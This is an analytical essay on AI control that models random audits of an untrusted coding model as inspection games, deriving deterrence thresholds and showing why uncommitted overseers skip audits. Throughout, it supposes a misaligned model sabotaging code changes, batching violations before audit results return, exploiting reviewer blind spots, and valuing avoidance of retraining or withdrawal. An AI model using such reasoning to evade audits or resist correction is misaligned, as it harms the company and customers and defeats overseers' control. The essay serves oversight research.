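# Credibility of random audits in the control of untrusted AI models

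## Random audits of untrusted AI output and the problem of keeping to them

Under a random audit policy, an organisation checks a randomly chosen share of an AI model's output and uses the rest unchecked. For example, a software company might let a capable model write about a thousand changes to its code each week. The company does not fully trust the model because it cannot rule out that the model is pursuing an aim the company would reject. So it sends a random quarter of the changes to a reviewer, who reads them for signs of sabotage, and merges the rest without review.

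Such arrangements belong to AI control, the part of AI safety research that studies how to use a model safely even if it is working against the people who run it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Our priority research areas*, lists among its research goals preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they may attempt them. The coding model is an *untrusted model*, which is capable but possibly misaligned. A *trusted model* is weaker, but its users are confident that it is not working against them. It may be too weak to write the code but still good enough to help check it. *Games for AI Control* (Griffin, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) studies setups in which weaker models and a limited amount of human help are used to monitor an untrusted programming assistant.

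The company is the *overseer*. It deploys the untrusted model, sets the audit policy and pays for the audits. An *audit* is a costly check of one output. The *reviewer* who carries it out may be a person or a trusted model, whose interests may differ from the overseer's. A *violation* is an output by which the untrusted model deliberately works against the overseer, so an unintentional bug does not count. The *audit rate*, p, is the probability that a given output is audited, here 0.25. The *detection rate*, d, is the probability that an audit finds a violation that is present. Reviewers miss some violations, so let d be 0.8.

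Why not read everything? If one audit costs 10, in whatever unit the company keeps its books, reading every change costs 10,000 a week instead of 2,500, and the company took on the model to save labour in the first place. Nor is a proper audit quick. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that even the people actively developing a complex system often do not understand what a change to its code will do, and they conclude that nobody can meaningfully oversee such changes in real time. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, describe an organisation with the same problem, which holds its costs down by looking closely at a random 10% of the AI-written code modules that pass a first evaluation. (The party they want to keep honest is the firm that sells access to the model and might quietly substitute a cheaper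 one. The model itself has no aims in their account.)

Auditors have to choose outputs at random because a model can adjust its behavior to a predictable selection. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random sampling in addition to audits triggered by an alarm, since agents may otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

### What an audit is for

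An audit can stop a bad output, deter the model from producing one, and help the overseer estimate how often the model misbehaves. One audit may do all three, but an audit rate that is high enough for one purpose can be nearly useless for another.

The easiest benefit of audits to calculate is the share of violations they stop. Where no better estimate is available, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage by detection by remediation. With p = 0.25, d = 0.8 and a company that removes every violation it finds, audits stop 0.2 of violations, and the other four in five reach the released software. If each of those does 1,000 in harm, as much as a hundred audits cost, that is poor protection. A company that wanted audits only to stop violations would have to read nearly all of the AI's output. It would also want to read it before merging, because a bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer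 that it catches in time, to use Manheim and Homewood's example, but a company cannot undo the leak of a customer database.

The same 0.2 chance of detection is far more useful as a deterrent. It may be enough to stop a model that would lose much more from being caught than it would gain from an undetected violation. The *deterrence threshold*, p*, is the lowest audit rate at which a violation is no longer worthwhile for the model. Because the model cannot tell which changes will go unread, the threat of an audit applies to all thousand, including the 750 that nobody reads.

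Random selection matters most for estimating how often violations occur. Suppose 250 random audits from a week's 1,000 changes find four violations, or 1.6% of the sample. If reviewers catch only 80% of the violations in the changes they audit, the best estimate of the true rate is 2%, or about twenty violations that week. A reviewer who picked out the most suspicious changes would probably stop more sabotage but could not estimate the overall rate this way. If the 250 random audits find nothing, the overseer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1.5%, so there could still be about fifteen violations a week. Even this assumes that violations occur independently and at a steady rate.

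Tax offices also aim both to measure non-compliance and to deter it, and they keep separate figures for the two. HMRC, the British tax authority, uses a programme of random enquiries as one of its main sources for estimating the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. When HMRC reports what its compliance work brings in, it also counts an estimate of the non-compliance it prevented and the losses that its court victories deter.

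Random audits can stop bad changes, provide data on the model's behavior, and deter misconduct, and these purposes depend to very different degrees on what the model believes. An audit stops a bad change whether or not the model expected it. It also provides data either way, although a model that expects audits may behave better than it otherwise would. Deterrence depends entirely on whether the model expects audits when it acts, not on whether anyone carries them out. The credibility of an audit policy therefore matters most for deterrence, and a low audit rate that should be sufficient in theory may protect very little if the model doubts that the overseer will keep to it.

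### Why a working threat gives a reason to stop

If the policy works, the model expects audits and writes honest code, and the company pays 2,500 a week for 250 clean reports. The model has already written the next change in the reviewer's queue, so auditing that change cannot alter what it contains. If the company believes that the threat of audits has kept the model honest, it also expects to find nothing. Skipping the audit saves 10 and seems to lose nothing, and the same is true for every other change in the queue. But a capable model could work this out in advance. If it concludes that the company will skip the audits, the threat no longer gives it a reason to behave well.

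Economists have studied this problem in regulation. *Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) describes a tension between trust and oversight, in which a regulator that trusts a firm to comply has no motive to keep monitoring it, but a firm that isn't monitored has little motive to comply. Its example is the Boeing 737 MAX. From the early 2000s the Federal Aviation Administration, the American air-safety regulator, increasingly trusted manufacturers to certify their own aircraft in order to save money, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two crashes of the new model killed 346 people, and a Congressional investigation largely blamed the regulator's insufficient oversight. The parallel with AI is loose, because the regulator handed over the checking as a matter of policy, whereas an AI overseer could leave its audit policy on paper and quietly stop carrying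 it out. But both face much the same pressure, because checks on a party with a clean record look wasteful.

Random audits are especially easy to skip unnoticed, because an unread change looks the same whether the draw didn't select it or the overseer skipped the audit to save money. A missing audit is easier to spot under a fixed rule, such as auditing every fourth change. Wagner and Knoepfle find the same problem in their model, where an inspector who is free to choose gains nothing from randomising because the agent cannot detect the inspector's lapses.

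A related problem arises in model training. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a solver that writes answers to programming problems together with an auditor that checks them. They argue that heavier penalties for the solver can weaken the auditor's incentive to check, because once the solver mostly behaves, checking uses resources and raises false alarms but catches little. Their solver gives persuasive wrong answers rather than committing sabotage, and their auditor responds to training rewards, whereas a company would respond to its budget. The paper therefore supports the argument that deterrence can undermine auditing, but it is not evidence of how real overseers behave.

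Overseers may still carry out audits despite this puzzle. A company may distrust its model enough that each audit is worth doing, or it may value the estimate of misconduct enough to keep sampling. Both are good reasons to audit, but they are separate from deterrence and may not justify as high an audit rate as deterrence needs.

### Moving first, and choosing at the time

Whether random audits are worth their cost depends on when the overseer decides. *Ex ante*, before the model has acted, 250 audits a week may be well worth it because the prospect of them changes what the model does. *Ex post*, after the model has acted, paying for an audit can no longer change what the model did. *Commitment* is an arrangement that makes the overseer carry out the audit policy even when skipping an audit would be cheaper at the time.

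Parking enforcement illustrates the difference between committing to random audits and deciding each time whether to audit. Suppose a town holds a public draw each morning to pick a quarter of its streets, and the inspector must check those streets. Drivers know this and pay for parking because the risk of a fine is too high. The inspector's work is tedious because he finds only valid tickets, and the town still has to pay his wages, but the streets stay in order. In a neighbouring town, the inspector decides each morning whether to go out. He would stay in if all the drivers paid, but they would stop paying if he always stayed in. Neither pattern can last, so he ends up checking some of the time and some drivers park without paying.

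Game theorists call the arrangement with the draw a Stackelberg game, in which a leader fixes a policy it cannot go back on, and the follower observes that policy and picks its best response. In the neighbouring town nobody is bound, so a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's behaviour is a best response to the other's. A council that announces patrols and then lets its inspector stay indoors is not a leader in this sense, because its announcement did not bind it. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) therefore require, in *Inspection games*, that an inspector who leads both announce his strategy and commit to it.

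The same distinction arises in the study of tax evasion. A feature from Caltech recounts how Louis Wilde, Jennifer Reinganum and Michael Graetz first modelled the American tax office and the taxpayer in a principal-agent framework, which does not treat the two players as equals. *The Tax Compliance Game* criticises economic models that look only at the taxpayer's decision and instead treats non-compliance as an interactive system. If the tax office can revise its audit rate whenever it likes, that rate is a prediction of what the office will do, and taxpayers may predict differently.

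The theory of what commitment achieves is fairly settled for one-time encounters. As Wagner and Knoepfle summarise it, when monitoring is costly, an inspector who can commit to inspections can obtain compliance, but otherwise must accept some cheating. Their own model avoids this problem because the relationship is long and lapses in compliance persist, so isolated, predictable inspections catch them. A single sabotaged code change need not create a lasting lapse of this kind. Saig and colleagues warn that a promise to inspect at a certain rate can be difficult to enforce. They show that, without enforcement, a declared rate between never and always is believable only if the party declaring it is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

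Commitment also has a drawback. *Commitment versus Flexibility* compares an enforcer who commits in advance with one who waits to see what the offender has done and then responds. Waiting is less useful for overseeing a coding model, because the overseer usually cannot see a violation until it has done the audit. But an overseer that learns something suspicious about a particular change would still want to be free to act on it.

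Formal work on AI control usually assumes that the overseer declares its policy first and the model then responds. Related work on audits does the same. Agarwal and colleagues point to recent Stackelberg models of AI oversight, and in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) the principal, who designs the audits, is explicitly the party that can commit. This assumption is reasonable for finding the best policy, but it grants the overseer the ability to commit, which is what is in doubt. The deterrent effect of an audit rate derived this way therefore depends on the overseer's ability to keep to it.

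### How an audited model differs from a taxpayer

Most of this theory was developed for people and firms. A taxpayer who underreports income, for example, risks back taxes and fines. A model owns nothing, so the overseer cannot recover any audit costs from the violations it finds. It can instead retrain the model or withdraw it from use. Either may matter a good deal to a misaligned model, since a model that has been given different aims or shut down will not pursue its original ones. AISI's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* notes that, unlike in most economics, developers can modify an AI's utility function (the formal description of what it wants) in response to what it did, and that a model aware of being in training may want to avoid this.

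How much a model loses by being retrained depends on its goals, which the overseer cannot observe. The overseer therefore has to guess how large a penalty retraining is, whereas a tax office knows its own fines. If the model is indifferent to retraining, or expects its goals to survive it, the threat of retraining may not deter it even when every audit takes place.

The size of the penalty is also limited. Saig and colleagues show that a user who can commit to an inspection rate and promise unlimited payments does best to inspect ever more rarely and pay ever more when an inspection goes well, until inspection costs almost nothing. They regard such contracts as impractical. In the Caltech models, taxes and fines together may not exceed the taxpayer's income. For an AI model, the limit is how much it stands to lose from retraining or withdrawal, so an overseer cannot make up for an audit rate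 close to zero by threatening something worse.

Audits could deter a model in two ways. Agarwal and colleagues begin from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain against the chance and severity of punishment. But they use "incentive" in a weaker sense, in which a model has an incentive to do something when training makes it more likely to do it, even if the model has no foresight. In that sense, only audits that take place can have any effect, because a skipped audit produces no training signal, so a bluff achieves nothing. A model that reasons about its situation is instead deterred by the audits it expects, so a bluff could work for as long as the model believed it. A real policy may work in both ways at once.

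The overseer of an AI model has one advantage that a tax authority lacks, because a company may run thousands of copies of the same model, all with the same tendencies in the same situation. Catching one copy is therefore evidence about all of them, and any retraining or withdrawal then applies to them all. Catching one taxpayer reveals little about the millions of others, who decide separately. Suppose copies of the coding model slipped violations into ten separate changes. If the audits are independent and the company has a 20% chance of finding each violation, it has about an 89% chance of finding at least one.

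The same uniformity makes the audits harder to keep up. *Inspector Leadership* notes that in practice inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. Auditors who inspect many taxpayers still keep finding violations, because a minority cheat. A single model is either misaligned or not, and the overseer can only assign a probability to its being misaligned, the *prior*, π. Audits will never find a violation if the model is aligned, or if it is misaligned but completely deterred by the threat. The overseer therefore can't distinguish these two cases from the audit reports, although skipping the audits would do harm only if the model is misaligned.

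## Setting the audit rate that would deter a model that believed it

We assume for now that the overseer cannot go back on its audit policy, and that the model knows this and knows the audit rate. Much of the economics of auditing makes the same assumption, although it is a demanding one for whoever pays for the audits. In *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019), the principal commits to expensive checks even though no agent will ever turn out to have lied. If we ignore the overseer's temptation to skip audits, we can find the lowest rate that deters the model in two lines of algebra.

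### The deterrence threshold

Take a single output and count the model's payoff from honest work as zero. If the model slips in a violation, an audit finds it with probability pd, because the draw has to pick that output and the reviewer has to notice what is wrong with it. With probability 1 − pd the violation goes through and the model gains g. If an audit does find it, the company removes the change, so the model gets nothing from it and loses l through retraining or withdrawal. A violation does not pay when

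(1 − pd)g ≤ pdl

Collecting the terms in p gives g ≤ pd(g + l), so the lowest rate that deters is

p* = g / (d(g + l))

For the coding model, let an undetected violation bring a gain of g = 1 and being caught a loss of l = 4. With d = 0.8, p* is 1 / (0.8 × 5) = 0.25. The company's audit rate of a quarter is exactly this threshold, and at 10 per audit, deterrence costs 2.5 per output. Only the ratio of l to g matters, so doubling both leaves p* unchanged. The calculation therefore doesn't require defining one unit of gain or loss, which nobody could do.

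The audit rate should be slightly above the threshold, because at exactly 25% the model is indifferent between sabotage and honest work, and the formula does not determine which it will choose. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* pessimistically assumes that once the principal has committed to its audit rates, the agents settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the principal. One of its examples also has a threshold of exactly 1/4. At that rate the principal is guaranteed a payoff of only 0.25, but just above it the payoff jumps to nearly 1.875. No best rate exists, because the principal could always do better by lowering any rate above the threshold slightly closer to it. For the coding company, auditing 26% of changes instead of 25% costs an extra 0.1 per change and gives the model an expected payoff of −0.04 from a violation. If the model broke the tie at 25% by sabotaging everything,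 the expected harm would be 800 per change. The pessimistic assumption seems right here, because copies of one model would probably all break a tie the same way.

The formula also assumes that a model loses its gain when an audit catches it. That holds if the company audits changes before merging them. If it audits them afterwards, the model may already have its gain, and the condition becomes g ≤ pdl, which raises the threshold to g / (dl), or about 31%. Agarwal and colleagues model this second case with an auditor that makes no mistakes. Their solver keeps its gain from misbehaving even if it is caught, so the critical audit probability is that gain divided by the difference between the reward for passing and the payoff for failing. Auditing before the merge therefore allows a lower audit rate and also prevents harm.

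### Weak reviewers and cheap ones

An audit rate cannot exceed 1, so a threshold exists only if d is at least g / (g + l), which is 0.2 in the example. If reviewers find half as many violations as assumed (d = 0.4), the company has to read half the changes. At d = 0.2 it has to read all of them. At d = 0.1 no audit rate deters the model, because even if the company reads every change, a violation brings the model an expected gain of 0.9 against an expected loss of 0.4. Hiring more reviewers of the same quality will not help in that case.

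Above that floor, the company should choose the reviewer with the lowest cost per unit of detection, c/d, which may not be the reviewer that detects the most. This is because deterrence costs cp* per output, which equals c/d multiplied by g / (g + l). Suppose a trusted model reads a change for 1 instead of 10 but finds only 30% of violations. The threshold audit rate rises to two thirds, but deterrence costs 0.67 per output instead of 2.5. Since pd is 0.2 either way, the two arrangements would stop the same share of violations by a model that ignored the threat.

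This arithmetic depends on d being accurate for the violations the untrusted model would attempt. A company might measure d by planting faults in test code and counting how many the reviewer finds. But the average over planted faults overstates d if the untrusted model has some idea of what the reviewer is bad at. A trusted model that finds 30% of planted faults could fall below the floor of 0.2 on the sabotage the untrusted model would attempt, and then its low price would be irrelevant.

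### Why checking a sample can beat checking everything

The argument for sampling changes is that it deters the model as well as reading every change would, with less reading. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a similar problem for a firm that raises money from an outside investor. Only the firm knows what its project earned, unless it pays for an audit. Townsend first considered contracts under which the firm pays a set amount when it does well and is always audited when it claims to have done badly. Such a contract is much like ordinary debt, with bankruptcy as the audit.

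Townsend then allowed the audit to be random. Suppose the project can earn a high or a low amount, and the contract requires an audit of every low claim. If a firm earned the high amount but claimed the low one, the audit would expose the lie and the firm could lose everything it has under the contract, leaving it much worse off than if it had told the truth. The two parties can therefore lower the chance of an audit somewhat below one without making it profitable to lie. They save on audits, which makes the firm better off and the investor no worse off. He called the result a major criticism of the fixed-rule contracts that take up most of his paper.

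The coding company also doesn't need to audit every change. If it did, a violation would have an expected payoff of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −3 for the model. Auditing a quarter of the changes raises that to zero, so the model still gains nothing on average from sabotage. Auditing the other 750 would cost 7,500 a week and prevent no further violations by a model with these payoffs.

*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) gives an example of the size of the saving. A principal wants to collect as much as it can from people whose wealth is 1, 2 or 3. Half of them have 1, a quarter have 2 and a quarter have 3, and an audit costs 1. The best scheme audits three fifths of the people who report 1, a fifth of those who report 2 and nobody who reports 3. This averages 0.35 audits per person and leaves the principal with 1.1 per person after audit costs. Auditing everyone who reports 1 or 2 would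 take 0.75 audits per person and leave only 1.0, even though the principal would collect all the wealth.

More surprisingly, Border and Sobel also find that efficient schemes give a rebate, or at least never charge more, when an audit shows that someone told the truth, so honest people have no reason to dread an audit. This also works in theory for an AI model. If the overseer gives the model something worth b whenever an audited output passes, the threshold falls to g / (d(g + l + b)), which is about 21% for b = 1. Punishing honest work raises the threshold because it makes honesty less attractive. If reviewers wrongly flag 10% of the honest changes they read, and the model suffers the full loss each time, the threshold rises to about 28%. Border and Sobel consider the extreme case of a principal who seizes everything after any audit, whatever it finds. Random auditing then loses its advantage,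 and a fixed rule does just as well.

Both papers assume that an audit never misses a lie, and neither includes an agent who lies regardless of the consequences. The savings from sampling depend on the model responding to the threat of an audit.

### Unequal stakes and a fixed budget

Border and Sobel's audit rates differ because some lies are more tempting than others, and some code changes are likewise more tempting to sabotage. Suppose sabotaging the login system would be worth 2 to the model and sabotaging a help page 0.1. With l and d unchanged, the thresholds are about 42% and 3%. The company should sort changes by what a violation could achieve and draw at random within each group. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* gives a general version of this policy. The audit rates its algorithm searches over leave the false reports worth auditing about equally attractive, so no effort goes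 into making one lie far less profitable than another. The principal gains nothing by waiting to see the pattern of reports before setting its rates, provided that penalties do not rise faster than payments from one category to the next.

Deterrence is harder for an overseer with a fixed number of reviewers. If the company can manage only 200 audits a week for its 1,000 changes and spreads them evenly, the audit rate is 20%, and a violation has an expected payoff of 0.84 − 0.64 = 0.2 for the model. A budget one fifth too small therefore loses the whole deterrent effect. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* proves a similar result for a principal with limited audits. Below a minimum budget, every possible policy has an equilibrium in which all agents claim to belong to the best-paid category. In the example with the threshold of 1/4, that minimum is one audit for every four agents.

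The company can do better by concentrating its 200 audits on slightly fewer than 800 changes, at a rate just above 25%, and auditing none of the remaining 200 or so. It has to tell the model which changes are in the audited group, because otherwise the model faces an average rate of 20% on every change. If the model sabotages every unaudited change, the harm is a little over 200,000 a week, compared with an expected 840,000 under the even spread, where it would sabotage all 1,000. That is still too high, so the company should have people or a trusted model write the unaudited changes. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, reach a comparable answer for a principal who shares out a good among agents and can audit only some of them. The best mechanism combines targeted random audits with allocations that depart from the principal's ideal. For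 an AI overseer, that departure would mean asking less of the untrusted model than it could do.

A tight budget also tempts the overseer to audit whatever is easiest to read. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) studies a principal who pays several agents and has a limited number of inspectors to check whether they follow safety rules. When inspections become more expensive, the principal inspects less and pays more, because a well-paid agent has more to lose. In one case study, the agents differ only in how much they cost to inspect, and the principal does best to ignore a large share of the expensive ones altogether. Fallah and Jordan point out that agents could therefore benefit from being costly to inspect. An overseer could respond by limiting the length or complexity of each change so that an ordinary audit can cover it.

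Deterrence may cost more than the harm it prevents. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* finds cases in which the principal should tolerate false reports because securing honest ones would cost too much. For the coding company, deterrence costs 2.5 per change, and each sabotaged change would cause 1,000 in harm. If a misaligned model would otherwise sabotage every change, deterrence is worth paying for when the prior π exceeds 0.25%. If it would sabotage only one change in a hundred, π has to exceed 25%, because the company doesn't know which change that will be and must pay for audits across all of them.

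### One policy behind many outputs

Because copies of one model share its tendencies, frequent misconduct is hard to hide even at low audit rates. At an audit rate of 1% with d = 0.8, the chance of catching any given violation is 0.8%. A model that violates in 1% of 10,000 outputs commits 100 violations. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%, and this takes 100 audits. A model that waits for one decisive opportunity and violates once has a 0.8% chance of being caught. To deter that single violation at the same audit rate, the loss from being caught would have to be 124 times the gain.

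How well a 55% chance of being caught deters a model depends on how its gains add up. Some plans succeed only if every step goes unnoticed. If the model gains 1 when such a plan succeeds and loses 4 when it is discovered, its expected gain falls to zero once the chance of catching at least one step reaches 20%. At a 1% audit rate, that happens at 28 steps, so low audit rates strongly deter long campaigns of this kind.

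Random audits are a much weaker deterrent when the model gains from each violation separately, because the company can retrain or withdraw it only once. Even the standard threshold is then too low. Suppose the audit rate is 25% and the model sabotages two changes in the same week, before any audit results come back. Its expected gain is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The company has a 36% chance of catching at least one, so the expected loss is 0.36 × 4 = 1.44. The pair is worth attempting even though a single violation was not, and larger batches are worth even more.

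The company can close this gap by holding back the week's work until the audits are done, and reading all of it closely if any audit finds sabotage. If the close reading also finds the second violation, the model keeps its gains only when the first round of audits misses both. Its expected gain falls to 2 × 0.64 = 1.28, below the expected loss. An overseer who relies on p* for a model that writes in bulk therefore needs both an audit rate and a rule like this for what to do after an audit finds sabotage.

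### When nobody knows what the model has to lose

All these rates depend on g and l, the model's own valuations, which the overseer can only guess. In the table, g = 1 and d = 0.8 stay fixed while the loss shrinks.

| Model's loss if caught (l) | Deterrence threshold (p*) | Audit cost per output |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12.5% | 1.25 |
| 4 | 25% | 2.50 |
| 2 | 42% | 4.17 |
| 1 | 62.5% | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 8.33 |
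| 0.25 | 100% | 10.00 |
| 0 | none | – |

As l approaches zero, p* approaches 1/d, which is more than 1 for any reviewer who misses some violations. A model with nothing to lose will attempt violations even if the company reads everything, since one in five gets through and the model loses nothing when caught. A company that replaces its models every few months may come close to this case, because withdrawing a model early takes little away from it, at least if the model expects to be replaced.

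A very large gain, like a very small loss, can make deterrence impossible. With l = 4 and d = 0.8, no audit rate deters a violation worth more than 16 to the model. The most dangerous violations may well offer such a large gain, if a single success would put the model beyond any later correction.

An overseer could treat l as uncertain and choose the audit rate with the lowest expected cost. Suppose the coding company thinks a misaligned model would have l = 4 with probability one half, l = 1 with probability one quarter and l = 0 with probability one quarter, and would sabotage every change unless deterred. A rate just above 25% deters a model with l = 4, a rate just above 62.5% also deters one with l = 1, and no rate deters one with l = 0. If π is 1%, audits and expected harm together cost about 6.5 per change at the lower rate and 7.5 at the higher one. If π is 2%, they cost about 10.5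 at the lower rate and 8.75 at the higher one. A rate of 40% is worse than 25% in both cases, because it deters no additional kind of model and the extra audits cost more than the harm they prevent. A small increase in suspicion can therefore more than double the best audit rate. The main weakness of this method is that the company has no obvious basis for its guess about l.

Agarwal and colleagues accept that the principal can't observe how its agents respond to rewards, so they try different sets of rewards for the solver and the auditor, observe what the two models do, and shift towards the sets that work best. On a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced hallucinated answers to programming problems by 52% compared with the best baseline. The procedure gets plenty of feedback on this task because wrong answers are common and a benchmark can identify them. But sabotage by a capable model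 might be rare, and a period without any would look the same whether the audit rate was high enough to deter the model or the model was waiting.

The overseer can also look for a deterrent that depends less on knowing the model's aims. Graber (2026), in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, treats the agents' characteristics as partly unknown and asks how to arrange their environment so that the feared outcome is not an equilibrium. In Graber's model of many interacting agents, one environmental variable can take a value at which nobody attacks, whatever the values of the four parameters that describe the agents. Graber says that this single worked example cannot show that the approach succeeds in general. Applied to audits, the approach suggests reducing g by limiting what an unread change could accomplish. For a model with l = 0.25, cutting the gain from 1 to 0.25 lowers the threshold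 from 100% to 62.5%. For a model with l = 0, a partial cut does nothing, because the model loses nothing by trying and any gain makes an attempt worthwhile.

Audits are still useful against a model that doesn't mind being caught, because the company can withdraw the model at the first violation it finds. If the model sabotages every change, and each audit finishes before the next change goes in, a 25% audit rate lets through an average of four violations, or 4,000 in harm, before the first catch. At a 1% rate, the average is 124 violations. These figures depend on p and d rather than on anything inside the model, so they hold even if every guess about its payoffs is wrong. But they are averages, and even at the 25% rate, the first violation has an 80% chance of getting through.

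## What happens when the overseer is free to skip audits

Suppose nothing holds the coding company to its announced audit rate of 25%. Someone at the company decides whether to pay for an audit of each change in the queue, and the model has this information when it writes the change. Only an audit reveals whether a change contains a violation, and the model cannot see whether the change will be audited, so each side must act on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

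### Why neither side can be predictable

Take a single change, and assume for now that the company knows the model to be misaligned. The numbers used so far give these average payoffs:

| | Model writes honest code | Model sabotages the change |
|---|---|---|
| Company audits | company −10, model 0 | company −210, model −3 |
| Company skips | company 0, model 0 | company −1,000, model +1 |

Auditing a sabotaged change still costs the company 210 on average, because the audit costs 10 and has a one-in-five chance of missing the violation, which would cause 1,000 in harm.

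Every cell of this table is unstable because one side can do better by switching, as with the parking inspector who decides each morning whether to go out. Agarwal and colleagues find the same instability in their game between a solver and an auditor. Their game has no equilibrium in which both sides choose predictably, as long as the solver is tempted to misbehave, the penalty outweighs the temptation, the auditor gains more from a catch than it loses by auditing, and needless audits leave it worse off.

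The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both sides randomise. One might expect each side to pick the odds that suit it best, but each side's odds have to leave the *other* side indifferent. If the company strictly preferred skipping, it would skip every time, so it mixes only when auditing and skipping cost it the same. An audit costs c, and if the change contains a violation it saves dH on average. If the model sabotages a change with probability q, the company is indifferent when

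qdH = c, so q = c / (dH)

This comes to 10 / 800, or 1.25%. The company's audit probability follows from the model's indifference in the same way. The model randomizes only if its average gain from a violation is zero, which happens when the company audits at the deterrence threshold, p* = 25%.

A company that is free to skip every audit still audits a quarter of the changes, and the model sabotages one change in eighty.

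### What commitment buys

Without commitment, the company loses 12.5 per change. It spends 2.5 on audits and loses 10 to harm, because 1.25% of changes contain a violation and four fifths of those violations get through. With commitment, it spends the same 2.5 on audits and suffers no harm. Over a week of 1,000 changes, the company loses 10,000 more when it is free to skip audits, all of it from harm.

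Committing to an audit rate in advance reduces violations, but the rate itself is the same as without commitment, apart from the small margin that breaks the model's tie. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, reaches the same result for an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods. The inspector uses the same random schedule with or without commitment, but with commitment the inspected party acts legally for as long as inspections remain, instead of sometimes violating. Inspections that can raise false alarms complicate the problem, but Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, also conclude that an inspector who announces the procedure in advance will get legal behaviour under reasonable assumptions. Avenhaus and colleagues treat this kind of leadership as a natural part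 of inspection games.

An audit rate of 25% can produce two kinds of behaviour because it leaves the model indifferent, so honest work and occasional sabotage are both best responses. If the company cannot go back on this rate, the model can settle on honest work and the audits continue at the same rate. But if the company is free to skip audits, it would stop auditing a model that always worked honestly, so it has a reason to keep auditing only if the model occasionally commits sabotage.

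Without commitment, the company is indifferent between auditing and skipping, so its loss equals the loss from skipping, qH, or c/d. With commitment, it loses cp*. The loss without commitment is (g + l)/g times as large, which is 5 times here, so commitment reduces the loss by a larger factor when the model has more to lose.

The company's loss, c/d, does not depend on the harm H. If violations were ten times as harmful, the model would commit a tenth as many, and the company's loss would stay at 12.5. This is less reassuring when the harm falls on someone else. Suppose the company bears only 100 of the 1,000 in harm from each violation and ignores the 900 that falls on its customers. The violation rate rises to 12.5%. The company still loses 12.5 per change, and its customers now lose 90.

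Cheaper auditing, by contrast, helps directly. Using the trusted model that reads a change at a cost of 1 and finds 30% of violations would lower the violation rate to 0.33% and the loss to 3.3 per change. That loss is still five times as high as it would be with the same reviewer under commitment.

### The paradox of penalties

An overseer whose model misbehaves might want to punish it more severely, say by raising l from 4 to 9. With commitment, the threshold halves to 12.5%, and spending on audits also halves. Without commitment, the audit rate still halves, but the violation rate stays at 1.25%, because c/(dH) does not depend on the model's payoffs. The company still loses 12.5 per change, because it saves 1.25 on audits but suffers 1.25 more in harm from the additional violations that go uncaught.

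The political scientist George Tsebelis described this effect in 1989. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) presents a simple version of his model in which inspections always detect crime. In equilibrium, the crime rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for catching someone. The inspection rate equals the criminal's gain divided by the punishment. Harsher punishment therefore reduces inspections but doesn't change the crime rate. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) suggests that this could explain why many field studies failed to find less crime under harsher punishment.

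In general, each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour. Rauhut (2015) calls this the strategic incentive effect in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*. Reducing violations therefore requires changing what the *inspector* gains or loses. If a tax office keeps the fines it collects, a higher fine does this by making each successful audit more profitable. An AI overseer collects nothing from a model it catches, so the paradox applies to it in full.

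Rewards can even increase violations. A bonus for passing an audit lowers the threshold for an overseer who can commit. But if the overseer pays the bonus itself, auditing honest work becomes more expensive, and the violation rate has to rise before auditing is worthwhile. With a bonus that costs the company 10 each time an audited change passes, the violation rate roughly doubles, to 2.5%. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) report in *Encouraging Compliance* that standard theory also predicts that bonuses for compliant people encourage non-compliance. They found in their experiment that fines deter, but theory predicts this for the game they used, so it does not count against Tsebelis.

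Increasing penalties can lead to more offences when the overseer delegates monitoring. In the model of *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, an authority sees how many offenders its agent detects, but not how hard the agent looked. Raising the expected punishment can then lower the highest level of monitoring the authority can obtain, so offences rise.

### Do people behave this way?

Rauhut and Junker tested the paradox in a computer laboratory at the University of Leipzig. Their 196 subjects earned money in a quiz and then spent 30 rounds as either potential thieves or inspectors. In each round, two potential thieves could steal from each other, and each had an inspector who could pay 5 points to check for a theft and earned 10 for uncovering one. A theft brought the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. The punishment was 6 points for half of the rounds and 25 for the other half. One experiment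 started with the low punishment and the other with the high one.

Theory predicts that half of the potential thieves will steal regardless of the punishment, and that the inspection rate will fall from 83% to 20% when the punishment is increased. The observed figures below are ranges covering the middle half of the round averages.

| | Predicted | Punishment raised midway | Punishment lowered midway |
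|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, low punishment | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, high punishment | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, low punishment | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high punishment | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Harsher punishment reduced inspections, but by much less than Tsebelis's model predicts. Contrary to the model, it also reduced theft, and this effect was stronger than the effect on inspections.

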